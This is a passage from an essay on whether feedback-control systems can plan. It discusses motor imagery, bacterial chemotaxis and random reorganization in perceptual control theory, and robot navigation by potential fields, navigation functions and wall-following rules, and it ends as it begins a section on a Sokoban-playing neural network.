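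Grush developed the proposal partly in opposition to the simulation theory of motor imagery, which holds that imagining a movement is simply running the brain's motor areas with the muscles disconnected. Grush agrees that motor areas take part. In experiments by Wexler and colleagues, people mentally rotated shapes while twisting a handle, and they did much better when both turns went in the same direction. But he argues that rerunning the commands isn't enough, because a motor plan is a series of muscle tensions or joint angles, while motor imagery is a series of sensations. To produce those sensations, the commands have to pass through either the body or a model of it.

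He illustrates this with the letters b and d. Someone who imagines twisting them by hand presumably uses the same motor commands for both, but the resulting images differ, so the commands alone can't determine the image.

Grush's other example comes from people who still feel an amputated limb. Those whose limb was paralysed before the amputation often can't move the phantom limb, while those who lost the limb without a period of paralysis usually can. He suggests that during the paralysis, the emulator learned that no command produces any movement. These patients know which movement they can't make, so their plan is intact and only the sensation is missing. The pattern has exceptions, and Grush's source for it is a personal communication, but he says his argument doesn't depend on this explanation being right.

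The argument applies only partly to Powers's circuit. A higher unit sends down reference signals, which specify perceptions, so a returned reference is already the right kind of signal. The conversion problem arises only at the lowest level, where outputs drive muscles. But the letters also show a gap at higher levels, because the circuit can't compute what follows from an action. When people turn a d upside down in imagination, they can discover that it looks like a p. In Powers's circuit, some unit would have to specify the p before the circuit could return it.

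The missing step can be simple. Hesslow, in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*, assumes that even a suppressed action can set off the perceptions that would normally follow it. He attributes this to learned association rather than to an internal model. But Grush allows an emulator to be a simple lookup table of past commands and their results, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Either would predict perceptions from outputs, which is all a world model has to do.

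Imagined actions sometimes fail, which the direct connection alone can't explain, because it would make them always succeed. Rieger, Boe and colleagues (2023) review experiments showing such failures in *A theoretical perspective on action consequences in action imagery*. People who imagine throwing darts report that the darts land in different places. Their imagined throws are more accurate than their real ones, but people who throw inconsistently, or too far to one side, tend to do the same in imagination. Rieger and colleagues think people are unlikely to be aware of these tendencies, which makes it hard to explain the match as a guess based on what people know about their own throwing.

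The results for typing are similar. People notice about as many planning errors in imagined typing as in real typing, but fewer errors in the movements themselves. In another experiment, people imagining colouring in rectangles correctly imagined finishing faster with a thick pen than with a thin one, but they also imagined finishing sooner than they really did. A similar effect appeared when they coloured for real without seeing the result, so a lack of feedback may explain part of this difference.

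These findings favour a loop that contains a model, though not a very accurate one. The dart results would also fit a mixture in which the imagined landing point lies between the bullseye and an accurate prediction.

### Where the alternatives come from

Taylor's loop carries one output at a time and returns one prediction for it, although Taylor says it would let unit A try out a variety of plans. The result still depends on the starting point. Starting with both taps closed leads to 4 turns of hot and 3 of cold, while starting with the hot tap 6 turns open leads to 6.8 and 1.6. Both settings give a flow of 10, but the first uses less hot water. To choose the first for that reason, the hierarchy would have to store both results and compare them. Like Powers's circuit, the world model has no parts for doing this.

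Other parts of the theory might supply alternatives. These could come from the branches of a program, or from random change, which the theory uses to explain learning. They could also come from memory. Taylor imagines a man in a tree who can't break off a branch by hand. If he has used cutters before, he may think of them. He might also have learned a general routine of looking for new tools whenever the usual ones fail.

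Powers and colleagues gave every unit a recording function, which could store the results of imagined plans. The recordings would need labels to show which plan led to which result. Taylor supposes that memories carry labels of some kind, such as whether a dinner took place at the Ritz or at an aunt's house. A unit at the relationship level could then choose between the plans, since it might perceive that one plank is safer than another.

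Perceptual control theory names each part that explicit search needs, but Taylor's loop doesn't connect them in a working circuit. Powers had already described people sorting through sequences in imagination, which suggests that he took an ability of this kind for granted. A world model makes this ability far more useful because it shows whether a candidate sequence would work, but it doesn't produce the candidates or choose among them.

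Grush writes that an emulator doesn't decide when to run offline and that some other system has to set its starting state. He also describes Murphy, a robot built by Bartlett Mel that reaches for objects with a three-jointed arm. A camera feeds a grid of 64 by 64 units. While Murphy moves its arm around obstacles by trial and error, these units learn how each motor command changes the picture. Later, Murphy can disconnect the arm and the camera and run through movements on the grid alone. If an imagined movement hits something, Murphy sometimes backs up and tries another. Once it has found a clear path, it carries out the whole movement in one go. The grid predicts the result of each movement, but a separate procedure has to propose the movements, reject the ones that fail and decide when to back up.

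A control theorist could reply that people seldom need such a procedure, because they can revise a single plan instead. Suppose a plank must be at least 4 cm thick to hold the planner's weight, and the planner can lift planks up to 6 cm thick. The planner first imagines a 2 cm plank, which breaks. That error increases the imagined thickness until the plank holds, at 4 cm. The planner considers only one plank throughout and adjusts it by relaxation.

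There is some evidence that people can make corrections like this in imagination. *Online corrections can occur within movement imagery* reports two experiments in which participants made or imagined aiming movements towards a target. In one, the target sometimes moved unexpectedly, and in the other, participants could no longer see what they were doing. Both changes affected the timing of imagined movements as much as the timing of real ones. But participants might simply have known roughly how long a correction takes and timed their imagining to fit. The experiments also concern brief aiming movements, which are much simpler than a plan for crossing a brook.

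The control theorist can add that programs handle many of the choices that revision can't. A traveller who plans to take the detour if the bridge is closed doesn't have to compare the two routes beforehand, because the plan includes both and the traveller chooses one after seeing whether the bridge is open.

This reply works well for familiar problems and for quantities that can change gradually. It works less well for the rock, where the planner considers lifting, levering and hiring equipment, predicts the result of each, and uses those predictions to choose. That is explicit search, even if the planner considers one option at a time and stops at the first acceptable one, or a learned program supplies the options in a fixed order. So revising a single plan is a real alternative to search, but a program that tests its branches in imagination is doing a small search.

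Learned branches also don't cover every possible plan. A plan with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, and nobody learns a separate branch for each. The planner can settle the choices one by one with ten tests if they don't affect one another. But if they do, a later choice may make an earlier one wrong, and the planner needs a way to go back and change it.

### The four questions with a model in the loop

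Like Powers's circuit, Taylor's loop settles a course before acting by setting goals that the lower units then pursue. With a model that represents time and a program that contains branches, the course can also include a sequence of steps and responses to events.

The plan depends on the model. If the limit in the model changes from 3 turns to 2, the imagined hot tap settles at 6 instead of 4, even though nothing else in the hierarchy changes.

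The loop by itself has only one candidate. A program can supply more and compare them, but then the program is doing the search, and the theory still has no circuit for that program.

With a model of the world, the hierarchy can detect that a course of action will fail before taking it, which Powers's circuit could not do. But the model doesn't supply an alternative. When both taps jam at 3 turns, the imagined error stays at 1 and unit A keeps raising its references. The hierarchy needs a program branch for that situation, or a change from outside the loop, to give up on a flow of 10 or look for another shower.

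## Steering by random change: where the theory uses trial and error

A change from outside Taylor's loop could be random. Perceptual control theory relies on random change for behaviour that nobody has learned or planned. Powers modelled this on how bacteria find food.

### How E. coli climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by spinning several long filaments. When they all spin the same way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. If even one spins the opposite way, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, as *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell* describes. The cell then sets off in a new direction unrelated to the old one.

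The cell can't aim at food, but it senses whether the concentration of an attractant rises or falls as it swims. It doesn't compare the concentrations at its two ends, because chemicals diffuse too fast over such a short distance, according to *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State*. The cell postpones its next tumble if the concentration is rising and tumbles sooner if it is falling. Runs towards the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts up the gradient although every new direction is random.

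The rule works with very little information. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) discusses an analysis by Henry Mattingly and colleagues, who found that the cell's internal response keeps only about 1% of the information that arriving molecules carry about the gradient.

E. coli only needs a trace of the recent past to compare with the present. It has no model of its surroundings and no internal state that fixes a future course, so it doesn't plan. But unlike cruise control, it can abandon a direction that has stopped working and try another.

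### The same problem with a space bar

In *Random-walk chemotaxis* (1989), the psychologist Richard Marken and Powers gave people the bacterium's problem. The player tries to get a moving spot on a computer screen to a target. The only control is a key that sends the spot in a new random direction. Players do well if they press the key as soon as the spot moves away from the target and leave it alone while the spot gets closer.

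The spot's average velocity toward the target was as much as 70% of what it would have been on a direct course. Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, said more cautiously that players of a similar program reach the target, on average, at least half as fast as they would by steering.

In *Selection of Consequences*, an online version of the task, Marken (2014) defines efficiency as the direct distance divided by the distance travelled. The two measures agree if the spot moves at a steady speed and reaches the target. An efficiency of 70% then means a path about 1.4 times as long as the straight line.

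A simple calculation shows how good that is. Suppose the target is at distance D and the spot moves at an angle φ from the direct course. The spot gets closer until it has travelled D cos φ, when it is D sin φ from the target. Over all the directions that bring the spot closer, cos φ and sin φ both average 0.637. The rest of the trip is the same problem on a smaller scale, so the average path L satisfies L = 0.637D + 0.637L. This gives L = 1.75D, an efficiency of 57%, even if the player rejects bad directions instantly. A player who rejects any direction more than 60 degrees off course, and presses again as soon as the angle exceeds 60 degrees, could reach 81%. So the best players were probably more selective than the simplest version of the rule requires, or lucky.

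Marken's program also includes two simulated players. One presses more often after a press that turned out well, as reinforcement theory would predict. Because the result of the next press is random, its spot wanders and hits the target only by accident. The other keeps pressing until its spot moves in a satisfactory direction, and the spot reaches the target. This is good evidence against the simple reinforcement rule, but it doesn't show that people use exactly the bacterium's rule. One difference is that people can usually see where the target is. Some also find the rule hard to follow. Robertson (1994), in *A Clinicians view of Reorganization*, recalled students who kept banging the space bar and had trouble leaving it alone when the spot was going the right way.

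### Random change in the control units

Robertson wondered whether steering by tumbles was reorganization or only adaptation. A tumble changes a bacterium's direction of travel, while reorganization changes the control units themselves, for example how strongly a unit's output affects each unit below it.

In Powers's account, reorganization begins when a vital variable such as body temperature departs from a value set by the genes. The hierarchy then changes at random until behaviour happens to bring the variable back. This can work without identifying the cause of the problem or predicting what a change will do, but only if a good change turns up before the organism dies. Powers admitted that his first version, which made random changes to the connections between neurons, seemed "maximally inefficient and unfocused".

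Lindsay had made this objection in *Behaving Man*. He asked how many ways 10¹¹ neurons could be organized into nine levels of feedback control, and what proportion would be viable. Powers also suggested in his book that the brain might send known test signals through its control systems and judge the effects. Lindsay replied that stability, the only criterion proposed, wasn't enough.

Powers conceded in the same book that reorganization need not be random in every respect. It might be random with respect to anything the person has learned, yet still eliminate bad organizations quickly. He had no mechanism for this until 1980, when he read a book on bacterial chemotaxis by the biochemist Daniel Koshland.

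*From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (Powers, 2009) describes a change to the theory's trial-and-error process. The earlier version jumped at random from one set of connection strengths, or weights, to another. The new version picks a random speed of change for each weight and lets the weights drift at those speeds as long as the error falls. When the error rises, it picks new speeds. In one model with two variables, this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as random jumps, and the advantage grew rapidly with the number of variables.

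Suppose every weight has to be within the right tenth of its range. A random jump then succeeds once in 100 tries with two weights, and once in 10¹⁹⁶ tries with 196. But on a smooth slope, half of all small changes reduce the error, however many weights there are. These improving changes do become less direct as weights are added. On average, they make 64% as much progress as a change in the best direction with two weights, about 11% with 50, and about 6% with 196. When Powers used the method to solve simultaneous equations, it also slowed as he added variables, but was still "respectably fast" with as many as 50.

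The model with 196 weights controls a simulated arm through 14 control systems. Each system begins by affecting all 14 joint angles, so the systems interfere with one another. By the end, most of the cross-connections have disappeared and each system controls its own joint. The model works when a single measure of total error triggers changes in all the weights, but it works slightly faster when each system changes only its own 14 weights in response to its own error. Based on this, Powers proposed that reorganization happens wherever an error is large and lasting, and that errors in vital variables affect higher levels only step by step.

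This answers part of Lindsay's objection. Blind change can organize a fair number of connections if small improvements show up in the error. But the arm model started with 14 systems, all on one level, that already perceived the right variables. It had to learn which outputs to use, whereas Lindsay was asking how nine levels of perception could arise. Powers thought that new levels might form from uncommitted neurons, but the arm model doesn't test this.

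### Which way to turn the dial

The bacterium's rule can also solve problems that an ordinary control unit can't. Hans Blom, a control engineer, raised one of these in an exchange with Powers in *Closed Loop* (1993), when he asked for the fastest way to get a spaceship to Mars. The answer is to accelerate at full thrust to the midpoint, turn the ship around and brake at full thrust until it arrives at zero speed. The only decision is when to turn. Blom wrote that finding this point is generally intractable, and so usually a matter of "trial and error (search) or creative insight".

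If the ship accelerates and brakes at 10 metres per second squared and turns 1 kilometre too late, it reaches Mars at 200 metres per second. Its distance from Mars shrinks all the way, so a unit that controls only distance gets no signal that it's time to turn.

A ship that brakes at a rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A unit with a better input function could perceive the difference between this and the remaining distance, and turn the ship when the difference reached zero. But that perception contains a prediction about braking, and the formula fails if the ship's acceleration changes as it burns fuel. Trial and error can find the turning point without a suitable formula.

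Powers replied that people rarely control a whole trajectory. He agreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks that a system with sensors for nearby obstacles can avoid them without planning a path. But Blom pointed out that Powers himself was searching for an optimum whenever he adjusted a model to match a person's behaviour. Powers accepted this and compared it to tuning a radio or focusing a lens, where "the amount of error doesn't tell you which way to move". He added that this sort of control happens but is neither common nor very tight.

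Suppose a radio station broadcasts at 100 MHz and the dial is at 99.8. The sound is poor, and turning the dial up improves it. At 100.2 the sound is just as poor, but the dial has to be turned down. A control unit that turned the dial up whenever the sound was poor would find the station if it started at 99.8, but would move away from it if it started at 100.2.

Plain feedback therefore needs an error whose sign determines which way to act. In a cruise control, a positive error means that the car is too slow, and opening the throttle makes it faster. The designer built this connection into the unit, so the unit doesn't have to discover it. If the connection has the wrong sign, the unit increases the error. Experimenters gave 20 chicks a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so that a chick could reach it only by walking away. The chicks kept walking toward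 the cup, which moved it farther away.

People can cope better with this kind of change. In a passage quoted in *People as Living Things*, Powers recalled another 1989 experiment with Marken, in which they reversed the effect of a handle on a cursor. Their control model then behaved radically differently from the real person.

The bacterium's rule needs less information than plain feedback because it uses only whether the error is growing or shrinking, not the error's sign. That is enough to tune the radio from either side of a station. But the error still has to change as the dial moves. Far from any station there is only noise, so the rule has nothing to guide it.

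### Random change on imagined errors

E. coli tests a direction by swimming in it, so it loses time when the direction is bad. A hierarchy in imagination mode could test changes without acting if the rule for random change used imagined errors. This combination is hypothetical, but the theory already includes both imagination mode and random change.

In Powers's original account, reorganization responds to errors in the body's vital variables. Imagination can't correct these errors, since an imagined meal doesn't raise blood sugar. The 2009 version fits imagination better because each unit responds to its own control error, which imagined signals can change. For planning, reorganization would also have to vary the reference signals instead of the weights, so that a bad idea didn't damage a working control unit.

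The unit with the squaring input function shows what random change could add. From x = −4, plain feedback drove the unit's perception further and further from its goal of 9. Suppose the random rule moves x by 0.25 at each step and first moves it down too. At −4.25 the size of the error has grown from 7 to about 9, so the rule picks a new direction at random. If the new direction is up, the error shrinks at every step until it reaches zero at x = −3. All of these moves, including the wrong one, happen only in imagination. If the lower units then receive −3 as their goal, the process counts as planning because it settled a course before acting.

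The rule also partly explains where new goals come from. Blom had asked Powers how a high jumper could follow a reference signal for a height the jumper had never reached. Blom rejected an imagined reference signal as an answer because nobody could prove or refute it, but he accepted discovery by accident. Powers thought the jumper could combine existing reference signals for parts of the jump in a new way, perhaps by imagining what an instruction meant. Random change in imagination could produce a new combination by accident before anyone tried it.

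The rule only just meets the definition of explicit search. It qualifies because it produces candidate directions, evaluates each by following it briefly in imagination, and keeps or drops it according to the result. But it has only one candidate at a time, needs to store only the current direction and the previous error, and can't return to an earlier candidate that was better.

The random rule is a form of search, even with almost no memory, because it generates changes without regard to the error and then discards the ones that fail. Powers described it as a "method of steep descent", and on a smooth slope it ends up where relaxation would, but in relaxation the error determines the next step, so there is nothing to reject. By the same reasoning, E. coli also searches, but in the world rather than in a model.

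Even so, the random rule would often plan poorly. With Powers's direct connection, it would accept impossible plans. A world model could correct this, but the rule could still stop at a local minimum. If the thread on the map lies along the north shore of the lake, small random shifts will almost never carry it to the south shore. Larger jumps could, but most of them would make the route worse, and the rule would lose its advantage over blind jumping. Powers wrote that the method was guaranteed to reach the best possible solution eventually, but he also said that it wouldn't work under all conditions.

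Plans at the program level are harder still. The bacterium's rule is efficient because the bacterium can keep going in a direction that works, but a choice between a bus and a taxi has no direction to continue in. In a plan with ten yes-or-no choices, the rule can still keep improvements one at a time if each correct choice reduces the imagined error. If only one of the 1,024 versions works and all the others fail equally, the system has to guess. It would need 1,024 guesses on average if it kept no record of its failures, and about 512 if it did.

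## The detour problem: robots guided by attraction and repulsion

A robot that always moves in whatever direction reduces its error can get stuck at a local minimum, such as a spot in front of a wall with its goal on the other side. Engineers have built many robots that steer this way, and their attempts to get them past the wall show what a feedback system needs to make a detour.

### Forces in place of a path

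In the early 1980s, robots usually avoided collisions by planning. A program computed a safe path, and the motors followed it. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, objected that these programs were generally several orders of magnitude slower than the robot's response. He proposed an artificial potential field, in which the robot moves as if the goal attracted it and the obstacles repelled it.

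If the robot is at x, the goal is at g, and the nearest point of an obstacle is at distance ρ, the standard formulas are:

attraction = k(g − x)

repulsion = η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ² if ρ is less than ρ₀, and otherwise 0

Here k and η are constants, and ρ₀ is the distance at which the obstacle starts to repel the robot. The repulsion points directly away from the obstacle and grows without limit as the robot gets closer. The robot follows the sum of the attraction and all the repulsions. Each force is the downhill slope of a potential, ½k|x − g|² for the goal and ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² for an obstacle, so the robot moves downhill on their total. This is the same process as in the imagined shower, except that the robot physically moves.

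The attraction is also the output of an ordinary control unit with reference signal g, perceptual signal x and gain k. Khatib identified it with the proportional term of a conventional position controller. The repulsion depends only on the present distance to the obstacle. The robot may need a geometric description of the obstacles to work out that distance, but it pursues its goal by feedback, without predicting the results of its movements or planning a course. A robot arm using this method avoided moving obstacles that it detected with a camera.

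### Where the forces cancel

Suppose k and η are both 1 and obstacles repel the robot only within 1 metre. The robot is half a metre from a long, straight wall, and its goal is 4 metres straight ahead, on the other side. The attraction is 4 and the repulsion is (2 − 1)/0.25, also 4, so the robot stops. If someone pushes it a little to the left, the attraction pulls it back, because the goal is now slightly to its right.

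Khatib acknowledged that a robot could come to rest like this in cluttered surroundings, and blamed the method's "local perspective". He wanted a higher level to supply intermediate goals and the force field to take the robot to each of them, rather than have the field replace planning. This arrangement is much like Powers's hierarchy.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, gave a more damaging assessment. They had developed a version of the method for CARMEL, a 125 kg robot that travelled at up to 0.8 metres per second. For their experiments, they switched off its sonar and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so faulty sensing couldn't explain the results. They found four problems that they considered inherent in the method:

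- The robot gets trapped in dead ends, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle.
- It may turn away from a doorway, because the repulsions from the two door posts add up to a force that points away from the opening.
- It can start to swing from side to side when it travels along an obstacle.
- It swings even more in a narrow corridor, where both walls repel it. In one run, CARMEL ended up hitting a wall.

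The swinging comes from delay. Koren and Borenstein showed that a robot following a wall is stable only if NV(τ + T) is less than 1, where N is how sharply the commanded direction changes with distance from the wall, V is the robot's speed, τ is the response time of the steering, and T is the time between sensor readings. For CARMEL, V was 0.8 metres per second, τ was 0.3 seconds and T was 0.065 seconds, so the robot was stable only if the commanded direction changed by less than about 2 degrees per centimetre. Koren and Borenstein suspected that other researchers had missed this problem because they used simulations or slow robots.

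Imagination could help with the swinging, since a robot that chose its path beforehand wouldn't have to react to each wall at full speed. It would not help with the dead end or the doorway, because the forces cancel in the same places whether the robot moves or only imagines moving. Koren and Borenstein first tried recovery rules for dead ends, but these tended to produce roundabout paths, so they switched to a global path planner whenever the robot got trapped. They later abandoned potential fields.

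### A dead end on a grid

A small grid shows why a world model isn't enough. It has five columns and five rows, and each cell is written as (column, row), with row 1 at the top. The robot starts at (1,3), and its goal is (5,3). Walls at (2,2), (2,4), (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4) form a pocket that opens towards the robot. The robot can move one cell at a time, up, down, left or right.

Suppose the robot makes a move only if it reduces the straight grid distance to the goal, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them, ignoring walls. At the start, this distance is 4. Moving to (2,3) reduces it to 3, while moving to (1,2) or (1,4) would increase it to 5. The robot enters (2,3) and stops, because the only way out leads back to (1,3).

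If the robot has a perfect map and runs the same rule in imagination, the imagined robot also enters (2,3) and stops. Like the model in Taylor's loop, the map lets the robot predict the failure but doesn't provide an alternative.

Random moves would eventually free it. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) proved that a robot can reach its goal among obstacles with probability 1 if it heads straight for the goal with added noise that fades as it gets close. But the robot may get stuck for a long time if an obstacle has a hollow in it. If the robot on the grid moves to a random neighbouring cell one time in ten, and otherwise follows the distance rule and breaks ties at random, it needs more than 6,000 steps on average to reach the goal. A robot that ignored the goal and always moved at random would need about 58. The first robot takes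 longer because, to get out of the pocket and round the wall, it has to move from a distance of 3 to a distance of 6 while the rule keeps sending it back.

Breadth-first search solves the problem directly. It lists every cell the robot could reach in one move, then every new cell the robot could reach in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

| Moves | New cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,3) |
| 1 | (2,3), (1,2), (1,4) |
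| 2 | (1,1), (1,5) |
| 3 | (2,1), (2,5) |
| 4 | (3,1), (3,5) |
| 5 | (4,1), (4,5) |
| 6 | (5,1), (4,2), (4,4), (5,5) |
| 7 | (5,2), (4,3), (5,4) |
| 8 | (5,3), the goal |

The shortest route therefore takes 8 moves. If the search records the cell from which it reached each new cell, the robot can trace the route back from the goal. One such route goes through (1,2), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (4,1), (4,2) and (4,3). The dead end at (2,3) doesn't stop the search, which keeps the other candidates open while exploring it.

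### Search paid for in advance

The same search can start from the goal and label each cell with its true distance, the number of moves a robot would need from there.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 9 | wall | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 7 | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

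Now the simple downhill rule works. At the start, the robot compares the 9 in the pocket with the 7s above and below, picks one of the 7s, and reaches the goal in 8 moves. The labels differ from the straight grid distances in only four of the 20 free cells. The start changes from 4 to 8, the dead end from 3 to 9, and the cells above and below the start from 5 to 7.

In *Navigation functions*, a section of his planning textbook, LaValle (2020) defines a navigation function as a set of labels that are zero at the goal and always allow a move to a lower-labelled cell from any other cell that has a route to the goal. His everyday example is an airport terminal where the gate numbers rise with distance from the exit. A traveller can find the way out without a map by walking towards lower numbers, because somebody else has numbered the gates in that order.

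The robot can follow such labels without search because it only compares neighbouring cells. The search happens earlier, when the labels are computed, and the work is proportional to the number of cells that can reach the goal (LaValle 2020, *Wavefront propagation algorithms*). On this grid, that one computation gives a route from each of the 19 other free cells, so a robot pushed off its route finds a usable label wherever it lands.

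The labels settle the robot's course before it acts, and changing them would change the course, but whether the robot is planning depends on who computed them. If the robot computed them from its own map, it planned by explicit search. If an engineer installed them, the engineer did the planning and the robot carries it out. For an AI policy, training might do the engineer's part. An observer can't distinguish between these cases by watching the robot move.

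One test is to block a cell, say (3,1), after the labels are finished. If the robot takes the northern route, it reaches (2,1), which is labelled 5, and finds that its only free neighbour is labelled 6. It stops there, although the southern route is still open. Under the old labels, (2,1) has become a local minimum, and removing it takes another search. A robot that merely inherited its labels could not continue, because it cannot do that search itself.

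Covering the whole space also requires far more computation as dimensions are added. In *Grid-Based Navigation Functions for Motion Planning* (2020), LaValle recommends a grid with about 50 to 100 points along each axis for mobile robots. At 100 points per axis, a flat floor has 10,000 cells, while an arm with six joints has a trillion, because each combination of joint angles needs its own label.

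### Smooth fields with one minimum

The original navigation functions were smooth fields, not grids. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, looked for a potential whose only minimum is the goal and which has the same maximum value, 1, along every obstacle. For a point robot in a round room with separate round obstacles, they found this one:

φ = γ/(γᵏ + β)^(1/k)

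Here γ is the squared distance to the goal, and β is the product of one term for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each term is zero at the edge of its obstacle or wall. For an obstacle with centre c and radius r, the term is |x − c|² − r². φ is 0 at the goal, where γ is zero, and 1 at the edge of any obstacle or the wall, where β is zero and φ reduces to γ/γ. Because the robot always moves downhill on φ, it never hits an obstacle or the wall.

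The whole number k determines how strongly the goal counts compared with the obstacles. If k is too small, φ can have minima away from the goal. Rimon and Koditschek proved that above some value of k, which depends on the obstacles, the only other places where the slope is zero are saddle points. Like a mountain pass, a saddle point is lowest in one direction and highest in another, so a small push is enough to start the robot moving downhill again.

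The robot is guaranteed to reach the goal from almost every start, and a robot placed at random has zero probability of landing on an exception. With a single round obstacle in the middle of the room, the exceptions lie on the line behind the obstacle, exactly opposite the goal. Robots on one side of that line pass the obstacle on the left and those on the other side pass it on the right, so a robot on the line can do neither. No smooth field can do better, for reasons Koditschek (1987) explored in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) adds that under any smooth rule of this kind, a suitably chosen disturbance, however small, can keep a robot away from its goal. To solve this, the paper's controller combines continuous feedback with switches between modes and is designed to succeed from every start.

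However, Rimon and Koditschek assumed perfect information about the position and size of every obstacle. Navigation functions exist for any robot and any set of obstacles, according to *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), but for more complicated shapes the designer needs a change of coordinates that turns each obstacle into a disc. For a U-shaped wall, this change would have to remove the pocket. Lang and Rimon (2026), in *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, say such transformations require a lot of computation and depend heavily on the environment. They avoid these transformations by writing fields directly for rooms with spheres and cylinders.

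These formulas don't compare routes, so the earlier computation doesn't have to be a search, but it must be global. The term for an obstacle at the far end of the room affects φ everywhere, and the designer must choose k with all the obstacles in mind. A robot that senses only nearby obstacles can't compute such a field.

### Changing the goal when progress stalls

A control theorist could answer that people walk around obstacles every day without labelling the floor. Powers had a simulation to support this, CROWD, in which simulated people walk to destinations and avoid each other. Powers (2004) explains in *CROWD for Windows* that one control system in each person steers towards the destination and another steers away from anything too close on the left or right. The person's rate of turn is the sum of the two outputs.

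In *Logical and sub-logical analysis*, a set of mailing-list posts, Powers (1993) recalled that he first gave each simulated person a map of the surroundings in 60 directions, which the person scanned for gaps. The program became very slow with 10 or 15 people, so he dropped the map. Without it, the people could still get out of a cul-de-sac, and observers thought they were looking for the opening. Powers replied that such a person "doesn't even know he's in a pocket". He argued that the logic level only has to pick the destination.

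This is good evidence that observers see planning where there is none, but it doesn't show that the method always works. CROWD's people steer as they walk, so they can get out of some pockets where the robot on the grid would stop, but deeper pockets may still trap them.

The hierarchy has another option. A higher unit could monitor progress towards the goal and, when progress stalls, give the lower units a different goal, such as keeping the wall on the right-hand side. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, proved that rules of this kind can guarantee arrival. Their robot knows its own position and the target's, and detects an obstacle only by touching it. Under their rule Bug2, it does the following:

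1. It moves along the straight line from the start to the target until it hits an obstacle.
2. It remembers how far from the target it was when it hit the obstacle.
3. It turns left and follows the edge of the obstacle.
4. It leaves the edge when it meets the line again at a point closer to the target, if the way ahead is clear there, and goes back to step 1.

On the grid, the robot enters the pocket at (2,3) and hits the wall 3 cells from the goal. It turns and follows the wall back out to (1,3), which is on the line but 4 cells from the goal, so it keeps following the wall. It goes over the top to (4,3), which is on the line and only 1 cell from the goal, and from there it moves to (5,3). The trip takes 10 moves, 2 more than the shortest route. If the robot didn't remember how far from the goal it hit the wall, it would rejoin the line at (1,3) and enter the pocket again, repeating this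 loop forever.

The guarantee requires a flat surface, fixed obstacles of finite size that don't touch one another, and accurate knowledge of position. If the target is walled in, the robot detects this when it returns to the point where it hit the obstacle without having found a place to leave. Bug2's path can be long because it may follow parts of a maze-like obstacle several times. A more cautious rule, Bug1, circles each obstacle completely and leaves from the point nearest the target. Its path is never longer than the direct distance plus one and a half times the perimeters of the obstacles near enough to matter. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no rule can do much better in the worst case without a map, because for every rule there is a layout that adds nearly a full perimeter per obstacle to the path.

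A robot that follows Bug2 in the real world is not planning, because it discovers its route by walking it. But if it ran the rule in imagination on a perfect map, it would trace the same 10-move route before setting off. It could then cut out the step into the pocket and back, leaving 8 moves, the fewest possible. So a hierarchy with a world model, a higher unit that changes goals and a memory for one distance can plan this detour without comparing routes. This counts in the control theorist's favour, but the robot always turns left, even if the way round to the right is much shorter.

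The wall-following rule depends on there being only two ways around an obstacle. In three dimensions there are infinitely many, as Lumelsky and Stepanov point out, and following the surface no longer guarantees reaching the goal. Getting a sofa up the stairs is harder still, because the sofa has three coordinates for position and three for orientation. At 100 points per axis, labelling every placement would take a trillion labels. People still get sofas upstairs, often by setting an intermediate goal such as standing the sofa on end. A higher unit could send that goal to the units that do the lifting, but the wall-following rule provides no way to find it.

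## A Sokoban network that forms plans without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid by walking into them. As with getting a sofa upstairs, this can mean moving a box away from its destination first. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Unlike the robot in the pocket, which could always back out, a Sokoban player has to detect a dead end before entering it.

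Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network to play Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network gained points for each box on a target and more for finishing a level, and lost a little with every step. Training made the moves that led to high scores more likely.

### Several rounds of computation per move

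Guez and colleagues called their design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A DRC network keeps its working state in layers of grids with the same layout as the board. At each update, the network recalculates the number on each square from the numbers on that square and its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board. The version researchers have studied most closely has three layers of 32 grids each, and it runs through all three layers three times, called ticks, before each move. The state carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it started earlier.

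After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of a set of levels it had not trained on. In the same comparison, a network with a learned model and 15 steps of built-in look-ahead solved 84%. On the hardest levels, explicit search still did better if it had enough time. A larger DRC network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in 10 hours.

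Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour, and they tested whether the network could use extra thinking time. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. A network that only matched each board to a move couldn't benefit from receiving the same board again. But the higher score doesn't show what the network computes during the extra time, or whether it settles on a future course of action.

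### A plan laid out on the board

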